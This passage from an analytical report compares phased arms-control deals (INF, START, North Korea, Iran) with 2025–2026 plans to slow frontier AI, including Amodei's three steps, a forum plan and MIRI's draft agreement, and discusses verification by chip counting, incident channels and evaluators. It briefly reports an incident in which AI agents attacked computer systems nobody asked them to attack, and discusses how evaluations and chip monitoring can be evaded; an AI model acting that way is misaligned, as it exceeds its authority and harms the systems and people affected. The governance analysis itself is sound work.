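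Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February. American negotiators presented a draft treaty on 4 March, according to a negotiating history that the CIA has released. On 8 December, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

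After Moscow gave up the link, it made further concessions, including agreeing to destroy its new SS-23 missile (National Security Archive, 2019). But the treaty also benefited the Soviet Union directly by removing American Pershing II missiles that could reach its territory from West Germany in about ten minutes. A critic of splitting could say that Washington took one concession and then asked for the next, but this gain made the treaty worth signing for Moscow even if nothing followed.

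Both sides still had much to trade. The Soviet Union kept its heavy long-range missiles, which worried American planners most, and the United States kept SDI. In September 1989 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a parallel agreement on space defences. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules.

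The Soviet government added a statement much like Smith's, saying that it might withdraw from START if the United States left the ABM Treaty. When the United States left in 2002, Russia remained in START until the treaty expired in December 2009. It did renounce START II, which had never entered into force and which the Russian parliament had expressly tied to the ABM Treaty. In both 1977 and 2002, a government that had threatened to abandon a working agreement preferred to keep it.

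The INF Treaty also helped START in practical ways. Inspectors from each country had worked on the other's territory since 1988, and START kept American monitors at the Soviet missile plant that the INF Treaty had opened to them. This is a clear case of institutional interdependence. It is harder to show that START would have failed without the INF Treaty. Negotiators had been working on strategic cuts since 1982, and by 1991 the Soviet economy was in serious trouble and communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen. A Soviet leader who wanted to spend less on arms had reasons to sign both treaties.

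In a book introduced by the National Security Archive (2017), Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton argue that the summits of 1985 to 1991 greatly reduced each side's sense of threat, but that Cold War assumptions led both governments to pass up further reductions. If they are right, the successful sequence may also have been slower than necessary.

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. All the missiles listed in 1987 had been destroyed 28 years earlier. Destroying them had made the first step hard to reverse, but it could not stop a government from designing new ones.

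### North Korea: a freeze first, dismantling last

North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, a plant to separate the plutonium and two larger reactors under construction. It also had about 8,000 used fuel rods, which probably held enough plutonium for around five bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, suspected that North Korea had already separated more plutonium than it admitted.

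Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze all these facilities and let IAEA inspectors watch them. The United States arranged 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and organised a consortium to build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, by a target date of 2003. North Korea could wait until much of the reactor project was complete to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium production, but had to do so before the key nuclear parts arrived. It would finish dismantling the old plants only when the new reactors were complete.

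This order left each side with something to withhold. Washington could stop the oil or the reactors, and North Korea could restart Yongbyon. Its weakness was the long wait between steps. Congress disliked paying for the oil, deliveries were sometimes late, and workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002.

In October 2002 American diplomats accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then separated the plutonium in the stored rods. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

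The freeze kept Yongbyon idle for eight years, during which North Korea could have made far more plutonium than the rods contained. But it left the plants standing and the rods in the country, so North Korea could resume within months. The more serious problems were an activity that the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see and a second stage that depended on a delayed construction project. Loss of American leverage does not explain the failure, because the promised reactors were still years from completion.

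The second attempt had no fixed order at first. In September 2005 North Korea promised the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia that it would abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes. The six governments agreed to proceed on the principle of "action for action", and to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". This wording hid a disagreement between North Korea and the United States over sequence. The next day North Korea said it would need the reactor before it disarmed. Washington said disarmament had to come first.

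The talks then stalled because the United States acted against a bank in Macau that held about $25 million of North Korean money. They resumed after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, and in 2007 the parties agreed on specific exchanges. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in return for 50,000 tons of fuel oil. It then began to disable the plants and promised to declare its nuclear programmes in full, in return for up to 950,000 more tons or equivalent aid. The United States also agreed to start removing North Korea from its list of states that sponsor terrorism.

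North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008 and submitted a declaration of its plutonium. American officials wanted to check the figure by taking samples at the site. In October they took North Korea off the terrorism list, relying partly on spoken assurances about sampling. In December North Korea refused to put those assurances in writing, and the six-party talks have not met since. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009 and tested another bomb in May.

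This is the best evidence in the four cases for the leverage argument. The United States granted a concession North Korea wanted before it had written terms for sampling, the measure the United States wanted. But the concession was fairly small, and most sanctions remained in force. Sampling would have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had kept, and a government that wanted to keep some bombs would probably have refused it no matter what was then on offer.

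Holding out for more has not worked any better. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close Yongbyon in exchange for relief from the main United Nations sanctions. Trump wanted him to give up more of the nuclear programme, and they left without an agreement.

### Iran: a short, renewable exchange

In November 2013, Iran and six powers, among them the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a limited exchange of concessions while they negotiated a larger agreement. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and diluted its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium or converted it to oxide. It added no centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and let inspectors visit its enrichment plants daily. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments over six months, along with sanctions relief on trade in petrochemicals, gold and car parts.

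The largest sanctions, on oil and banking, remained. The instalments released only about 4 percent of the roughly $100 billion Iran had abroad, most of which it could not use freely. Iran kept its plants and most of its enriched uranium. Either side could have returned to its earlier position fairly quickly, and both would have lost something by doing so.

The exchange took effect in January 2014. The parties missed their July deadline and extended the terms to November, then missed that deadline and extended them to the end of June 2015. Iran received about $700 million a month throughout. With monthly payments, each extension secured more time under the nuclear limits, and Iran could not collect years of relief in advance. Renewal carried a risk that an interim arrangement comfortable for both sides would replace the final one. The large sanctions still in place probably prevented this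 by giving Iran a strong reason to reach a final agreement.

The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015. Iran accepted a limit of 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years, and tighter limits on centrifuges for ten years. The parties again staged the exchange. Iran first removed most of its centrifuges and shipped out about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium. The main sanctions were lifted in January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken these steps, so the confirmation served as a transition condition. The agreement also let any of the six powers force United Nations sanctions back into place.

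Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. In effect, he was arguing that the agreement was an early measure that had used up the leverage needed for a broader one. The United States regained that leverage by reimposing sanctions, but no broader agreement followed. Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

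The United States could reverse its concessions faster than Iran could, because an American president could restore sanctions with a signature, while Iran needed time to reinstall centrifuges and rebuild its stock of enriched uranium. Iran had accepted this risk in 2015, and the American withdrawal gave it a reason to ask for more durable terms next time.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The next case came after two wars. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then shut out the inspectors. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to an IAEA estimate reported in Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*. Britain, France and Germany forced the return of United Nations sanctions in September 2025. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again. Iran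 closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

On 17 June the two presidents signed a 14-paragraph memorandum, which an American official read out to reporters (transcript in Axios, *READ*, 2026). The blockade would end over 30 days, in proportion to the number of ships Iran let through. The United States would waive sanctions on Iranian oil at once and release frozen funds. Iran repeated its promise not to build nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to dilute its enriched stockpile, but the two sides left the schedule and the whole question of enrichment to a final deal within 60 days.

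Under paragraph 13, talks on the final deal would begin only after the ceasefire, the shipping measures and the financial relief had started, and would deal "exclusively" with the other paragraphs. Washington therefore could not reopen the terms of the early relief in the nuclear talks, although the talks could continue only if the relief did.

A senior American official described the arrangement differently to CNN, saying it gave Washington a "dial" to increase relief as Iran's behaviour improved (KQ2, 2026). This was true of relief from the wider sanctions, which depended on the final deal, but less true of the oil waivers. The memorandum promised the waivers until sanctions ended, with no nuclear condition, although the licence the Treasury issued ran only to 21 August.

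Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*, criticised the memorandum for leaving the limits on enrichment and stockpiling for later. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reports that politicians of both American parties called it a win for Iran, while Vice President JD Vance denied that Iran's benefits were one-sided. Iran did promise to reopen the strait in return for the early relief. But whereas in 2013 it had accepted nuclear limits that inspectors checked every day, in 2026 it promised only to keep its nuclear programme as it was, and inspectors could not see what state the programme was in. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said a week after the signing that inspections would have to wait for the final agreement.

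The first step failed before the parties could test the second. About two weeks after the ceasefire announcement, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. The 60 days ended on 17 August without a final deal. The memorandum had called for Iran to use its "best efforts" to let ships pass and had left the future administration of the strait for discussion with Oman. The parties therefore disagreed about the early measure itself, and its failure is weak evidence about whether it would have helped or hurt the nuclear talks.

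In September negotiators discussed another phased deal, in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift the blockade. According to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026), neither government wanted to give up its leverage first. The Korea Times' *Mediators working to broker US-Iran deal, but major hurdles remain* (2026) describes a proposal to deal with the strait first, then the blockade, then sanctions. One regional official said Washington also wanted nuclear concessions, including the return of inspectors.

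By then, the previous failure had become an obstacle. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports that Abbas Araghchi, the Iranian foreign minister, asked what use an agreement would be if someone violated it two months later and the war resumed. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment.

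By early December a senior Iranian official had said that the strait would stay closed until seven Iranian conditions were met in full, and Trump did not want an interim deal, according to Okaz. In Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), Araghchi still called the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks. The IAEA was asking Iran to readmit inspectors through gradual technical steps, which would be separable from the dispute over the strait, but Iran had not agreed.

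### How much can four cases prove?

Four cases are enough to disprove a universal rule. The INF Treaty and the 2013 exchange with Iran were both separable from the larger agreements that followed them, so a separable early measure does not always prevent a later one. The North Korean agreements show that years of apparent progress on an early measure may not lead to a later one.

These cases cannot show how likely either result is. They are famous, were chosen because their terms differ, and each produced at least one early agreement. A fair sample would include negotiations in which one side insisted on a package and got nothing, as the West did in 1957. Between one step and the next, the Soviet Union also invaded Afghanistan, Gorbachev came to power, and American presidents reversed their predecessors' policies. Any of these changes may have mattered more than the order of the measures.

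A larger dataset would help if it recorded that order. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, held in a database at Uppsala University, by type of oversight and found that nearly 40 percent had none. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, but none in the 2000s. This counts against the idea that successful inspections keep leading to more inspections, though it does not show what would have happened to any particular sequence.

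*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, uses the same database to score the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START scored highest (58.7), followed by its 2010 successor, New START (56.8), the INF Treaty (53.7) and the 2015 Iran agreement (48.8). Three of these four followed an earlier agreement between the same main parties, as one would expect if governments learn from a first round of inspections. The paper instead attributes the high scores to both sides having equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. The scores cannot separate the two explanations, because the same governments signed the INF Treaty and START within four years of each other.

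Neither study records whether an agreement was separable from a larger plan, when its early measures expired or whether a later stage followed. Even with that information, a simple comparison of success rates could mislead. Governments tend to split a package when they think they can't agree on all of it, so separate measures may have a poor record of leading to larger agreements because negotiators use them in the hardest cases.

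| Case | First step | Main leverage left | Expiry and reversibility | Link to the next step | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT, 1972 | Limits on missile defences; freeze on launchers | New warheads on both sides; larger Soviet missiles | No end date for defences; five years for launchers | American threat to leave the ABM Treaty, never carried out on those grounds | SALT II signed in 1979 but never ratified; ABM Treaty ended in 2002 |
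| INF, 1987 | Elimination of medium-range missiles | Soviet heavy missiles; American SDI | No end date; missiles destroyed | Soviet Union dropped its link to SDI | START in 1991; INF Treaty ended in 2019 |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium freeze in return for fuel oil | New reactors; the old plants and fuel rods | No end date; reversible within months | Past production to be checked before key reactor parts arrived | Collapse in 2002–03; first bomb test in 2006 |
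| North Korea, 2005–08 | Shutdown and partial disabling in return for oil and removal from the terrorism list | Most sanctions; bombs and plutonium | No end date; partly reversible | "Action for action", without an agreed order | Collapse over sampling in 2008; second bomb test in 2009 |
| Iran, 2013 | Enrichment limits in return for instalments of frozen money | Oil and banking sanctions; centrifuges and most of the uranium | Six months, then renewed; reversible by both sides | Deadline for a final agreement, extended until mid-2015 | Agreement in 2015; American withdrawal in 2018 |
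| Iran, June 2026 | Reopened strait in return for an end to the blockade and oil waivers | Most sanctions; uranium stockpile and enrichment | 60 days for free passage and talks; reversible within days | Final talks only while the first measures continued | Fighting resumed within weeks; no final deal by early December |

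## What phased plans have been proposed for advanced AI?

Since 2024, campaigners, researchers and the head of one AI company have published plans to slow or stop the most advanced AI work in stages. They fear that people may not be able to control superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every mental task. Companies train an AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to set the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The planners also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over this work and build their own successors. The plans differ over who should act first, when to stop, and how well inspectors must be able to check an agreement before anyone signs it.

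In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, an early phased plan. Governments would first adopt national measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions that could survive rivalry between states, and only then develop powerful AI under human control. The first phase could stand alone, because a country can pass such laws without a treaty. But the plan relied on independent regulators, which fit poorly with China's political system. Beijing might more easily accept a body that relied on technical competence and verifiable results, as China's civil nuclear industry does.

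*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) also starts with domestic regulation. Governments would require risk assessments and approvals for models above a computation threshold. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor the national rules, and an agreement on advanced chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would back them up.

### Amodei's three steps

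In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

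He called his goal "pacing the frontier", a phrase from the title of an open letter of July 2026. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe. His three steps are:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
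2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support because it is legally difficult, presumably under competition law.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step resembles bank regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, so it is separable, but Amodei also calls it the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. He adds that the steps need not come "strictly in order", so evaluators could start work while diplomats were talking to China.

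Amodei put China last partly because he did not want a slowdown to let it overtake the United States. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to protect American models from theft. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* had objected to a similar order in one of his earlier essays. It argued that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances, so wide participation should be built in from the beginning. Amodei's flexible order partly answers this objection, but he still asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's supply of chips.

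### A scramble and three phases

A plan posted on an internet forum in September 2026 starts with an American president suddenly alarmed about superintelligence. Its author expects that moment to resemble the Cuban missile crisis, when about fifteen people made the main decisions in thirteen days. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by comparison, took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect.

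The plan begins with a "scramble" of two to four weeks, in which the government decides what it wants and gets a first deal. Phase 1 is an interim deal that gains about three months. The president would ask the main American companies to sign a voluntary charter, with ways for them to check on one another, and would negotiate with China. Data centres above a certain size would face strict rules, to delay the training of any model capable of recursive self-improvement. Phase 2 is a lasting agreement among all nations, with a much stronger inspection system and probably a role for Congress. In Phase 3, people would build superintelligence if they still wanted it and knew how to build it safely.

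The United States could begin parts of Phase 1 alone because it is ahead, but the author does not want it to go far without China. The limits would take effect only as companies approached recursive self-improvement, partly because an immediate pause lacks political support and partly because experience with today's models helps make later ones safe. Amodei similarly argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since models then could not yet deceive people or act on their own in ways worth studying.

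### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants to stop much sooner. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two powers paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the coalition would have to bring in or restrain every other country.

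The agreement sets two compute thresholds for training runs. It would ban runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for other runs above 10²². The ban would cover a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The H100 was a leading Nvidia chip in the mid-2020s, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

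The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because better methods would make the thresholds less useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that originally needed about 8 × 10²⁵. The limits on training and on research therefore depend on each other, like the missile and troop cuts of 1961.

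MIRI has given mixed advice about reaching this agreement in stages. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advises governments against starting with smaller steps, because the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. It would give countries 120 days after the treaty took effect to move their larger groups of chips into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues add an appendix with six stages but describe it as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In a later post, however, the MIRI Technical Governance Team refers to "our recommended rollout phases", which begin with transparency and confidence-building. MIRI's researchers seem to prefer adopting the full agreement at once but would accept stages if governments are not ready for it.

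In the first of the six stages, the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other critical systems. Both countries would start tracking chips and studying ways to verify their use. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and give notice of very large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the actual limits and test inspection methods, and in the fourth, they would put the agreement into force. The last two stages cover solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

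| | Order of measures | Parties | Condition for moving on | Can the first step stand alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | Evaluators; limits among companies in democracies; global coordination | One company, then the industry, then rival governments | None; the order is flexible | Yes |
| Forum plan, September 2026 | Emergency talks; interim deal; lasting deal; safe superintelligence | American government and companies, then China, then all nations | Left open for the lasting deal; safety and public support for the last phase | For about three months |
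| MIRI agreement, 2025 | Training limits, chip monitoring and research limits together | United States and China, then nearly all states | Limits end only after years of proven success in AI safety, among other conditions | No, it is a single package |
| MIRI's six stages, 2025 | Declaration; disclosures; tests of inspection; full agreement; safety work; superintelligence | United States and China, then others | Tests of chip inspection come before the full agreement; otherwise unspecified | Yes |

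The American disarmament outline of 1962 specified who would decide whether a stage was complete and how they would vote. None of these AI plans is as precise about its early stages. The forum author lists the missing rules as open questions, including who would decide that a pause should end and how to keep that decision from those who would profit from it. MIRI's researchers are more specific about when to lift the limits. They would first want wide agreement among experts that the safety methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring.

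### What companies and governments had done by December 2026

Amodei's first step has made the most progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk supported the plan too, but doubted that research would slow. He thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei had described, since the Hugging Face attack began during a company's own tests.

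On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Two months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord supported steps similar to his own and that outside evaluators had begun working with Anthropic.

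The evaluators may not have the access he promised. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the companies for letting evaluators in but wrote that the companies were withholding fully employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. Britain also refused inspectors in the early 1930s to protect its secrets. An evaluator with limited access can still find problems, but cannot give a rival company or government much assurance about the parts of the company that remain closed.

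For the second step, Amodei now wanted a law. In his November essay he proposed five elements for one that would apply to the leading developers:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new leading model or to use it internally, as well as when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
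- All leading companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop the training or use of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic is trying out a weaker version of the waiting period. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will not use it for research meant to make the next generation more capable, though safety and security research can continue. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. Diario TI's *Amodei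 pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

One critic of the plan, Karpf (2026), agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race could lead to terrible results, but asked whether the industry should police itself, since Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. Amodei partly accepts this point in his November essay, where he says that self-regulation is not enough. Other critics thought slowing down was too weak a response. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because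 he believes companies can build it safely.

The third step has produced a channel for talking but no limits. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. The incident channel resembles the secure communications in the second of MIRI's six stages. That stage also includes reporting large training runs to each other, which would reveal much more, but the governments had not agreed to do this. The forum plan and the MIRI agreement remained proposals.

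### A quick deal or strong checks?

The forum author argues against waiting for advanced inspection technology. Some specialists want the United States to sign an agreement with China only when tamper-proof devices can show what a chip is doing. The author thinks a frightened president would not wait for such devices, or trust them if they were new. The government would instead use familiar methods, such as spies, satellites, export records and inspections. Only a few data centres could run the largest training jobs, so these methods might be good enough for a few months.

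The author also expects the first deal to fund better verification. Fewer than 100 people now work full-time on verifying AI agreements. After a crisis, the author would not be surprised if that number grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold, to as many as 100,000. Work on the most sophisticated devices can therefore wait while officials prepare the simple methods they would need in the first weeks.

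Scher and colleagues put more weight on verification. They expect the United States and China each to assume the other is hiding chips, so each must be able to check the other to its own satisfaction. Asking owners to volunteer their chips for monitoring would be easier politically but would not settle those suspicions. Software that reports a chip's location would not settle them either, because an owner could decline to install it and a government could probably defeat it.

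Yet they also oppose waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train next, which would require more intrusive inspections. Chips also keep spreading, and governments that recognise the military importance of AI may start building secret data centres. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips while engineers develop devices to replace some of the visits. At first, these inspections would be much like those the forum author proposes. The larger disagreement is about how much an agreement with such simple checks can safely cover, and for how long.

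The forum author estimates that China is eight to ten months behind the most capable American models. If the United States stopped for three months while China continued at full speed undetected, China would close about a third of that gap. Two renewals on the same terms would close all or nearly all of it. MIRI estimates the gap at six months, in which case one renewal would be enough. In practice China might move more slowly, because it would have no new American models to learn from. A weakly checked deal is therefore a tolerable risk for the United States if it is short, but becomes a poor one if the better inspection system is late.

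The Chinese government would instead risk falling further behind. If American companies broke the deal, China could end the three months twelve months behind rather than nine. It might reasonably ask for inspectors inside American companies before it agreed to stop, but those companies have so far been reluctant to show everything even to evaluators they invited.

Three months is also very little time to recruit thousands of inspectors, agree on what they may see, and bring in other countries. The author's comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests the interim deal would need several renewals. Negotiators should probably decide in advance what checks a renewal would require. Whether a quick first deal would make the lasting one harder to reach is a separate question.

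### Can inspectors count AI?

On one view, past arms control is a poor guide to AI because it has worked best with large objects such as battleships and missile silos. An AI model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. The same model may help a doctor write letters and help a criminal break into a bank, so a limit on the number of models would do little. A general ban on AI would also block far more peaceful uses than a ban on missiles, which have few.

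The usual proposal is for inspectors to count chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that American firms design most of the chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Each H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with 10,000 of them draws seven megawatts before cooling. SALT I negotiators made a similar choice when they limited launchers instead of missiles.

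How well this works depends on the size of the training run. The draft treaty rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. If chips run at half that speed, 16 of them would need four years to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so small unmonitored groups of chips pose little threat. But 1,000 hidden chips would reach it in a little over three weeks. They would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and would draw less than a megawatt, and Scher and colleagues expect satellites to be useful mainly for sites with more than 10,000 chips. A run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 chips almost eight months. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of finding very large projects, but enforcing a limit as low as 10²⁴ would depend much more on sales records, informers and searches.

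Counting chips also does not show what they are used for. A monitored data centre may be running a finished model for customers, which the MIRI agreement allows, or training a new one. To tell the difference, inspectors currently need to be in the building, where they may also see commercial or military secrets. If training methods keep improving, ever smaller groups of chips will matter. At a threefold improvement each year, a single chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. MIRI's researchers therefore want to restrict research, but research is much harder to track than chips. They would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which they hope is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

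Diario TI reports that Amodei favors limits based on what a model can do over caps on computing power, and that he wants an agency to set the levels. He has not proposed any values. These limits would relate more directly to the danger, and a national regulator could require a company to submit its model for tests, but a rival government would be much less willing to hand over its best model. Scher and colleagues suggest that an international body could test models in its own facilities and give other countries only a summary, but both powers would first have to trust that body to keep their secrets.

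His proposed waiting period would be the hardest of these limits to check from outside. During the 60 to 90 days, a company could use its new model for safety research but not to make the next model more capable. Both uses would run the same model on the same chips, so telling them apart would require reading the researchers' work.

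## Could early AI measures weaken later limits, and what terms would prevent it?

Most of these plans begin with a measure that could stand alone. Governments could open a channel for reporting AI incidents, keep a register of large computing sites or set a compute threshold, and companies could let outsiders test their models. Any of these might make a stricter limit easier to reach later, or might make it harder by calming the public, using up leverage or leaving time for chips to accumulate. No government has yet followed one of these measures with an international limit, so the evidence comes from technical studies, draft treaties and economic models.

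### An incident channel

The channel that the United States announced after the September 2026 summit with China is what diplomats call a confidence-building measure, and it restricts nothing. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain that these measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, while arms control sets limits. They think it may be too early for arms control on AI, because countries are still deciding what they want from it. They point to confidence-building as another tool, which governments used throughout the Cold War.

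Neither government loses much leverage by setting up a channel, because neither gives up anything the other would have made concessions to get. The main risk is false reassurance. After an accident, a government can point to the channel as proof that it is dealing with the problem. It also has reason to withhold its worst incidents, since a full report would reveal what its systems can do, so a year of minor reports could make AI look safer than it is.

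*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more hopeful about early steps. It argues that successful agreements often build on earlier ones about similar technologies. For example, the 1997 ban on landmines probably helped to produce the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. But both of those agreements were bans on weapons. A channel for reporting accidents and a limit on training have much less in common, so this history is weak evidence that the first would lead to the second.

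Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes an intermediate measure. The United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but they could still go ahead. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on what AI can do, though he thinks it would make surprises less damaging. The measure depends on both governments expecting any small lead to be temporary. If one thinks a lead could become permanent, it has little reason to warn its rival.

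The incident channel would prepare governments for such declarations better if it had deadlines. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to answer it. The two governments could adopt the same timetable now and set a date for talks on declaring training runs, which would make it harder to present the channel as a complete policy. But a government may report fewer incidents if every report brings questions it must answer within five days.

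### Tests by outside evaluators

Someone has to measure what AI models do before governments can limit it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an international agency could test models trained within the treaty's limits and use the results to decide whether those limits should change. Evaluators already working inside companies could provide some of the first results and would learn which tests are worth repeating.

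A passed test, however, may weaken the case for any limit. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that evaluators catch 80 percent of the dangerous ones and never fail a safe one. A model that passes still has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. Two years later, three new models in ten are dangerous, and evaluators catch only 40 percent of them because they are harder to test. A model that passes now has about a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. In this invented example, a long series of passes could look like a good safety record even though the chance that a passing model is dangerous has grown about tenfold.

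Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a similar method for detecting in advance the harm an AI system might do. Researchers are studying what goes on inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

A foreign government would also have to trust that the test was genuine, for instance that the company had submitted the model it actually uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of evaluations as one of three goals for verification, along with locating AI chips and making sure that known chips are not carrying out a large training run.

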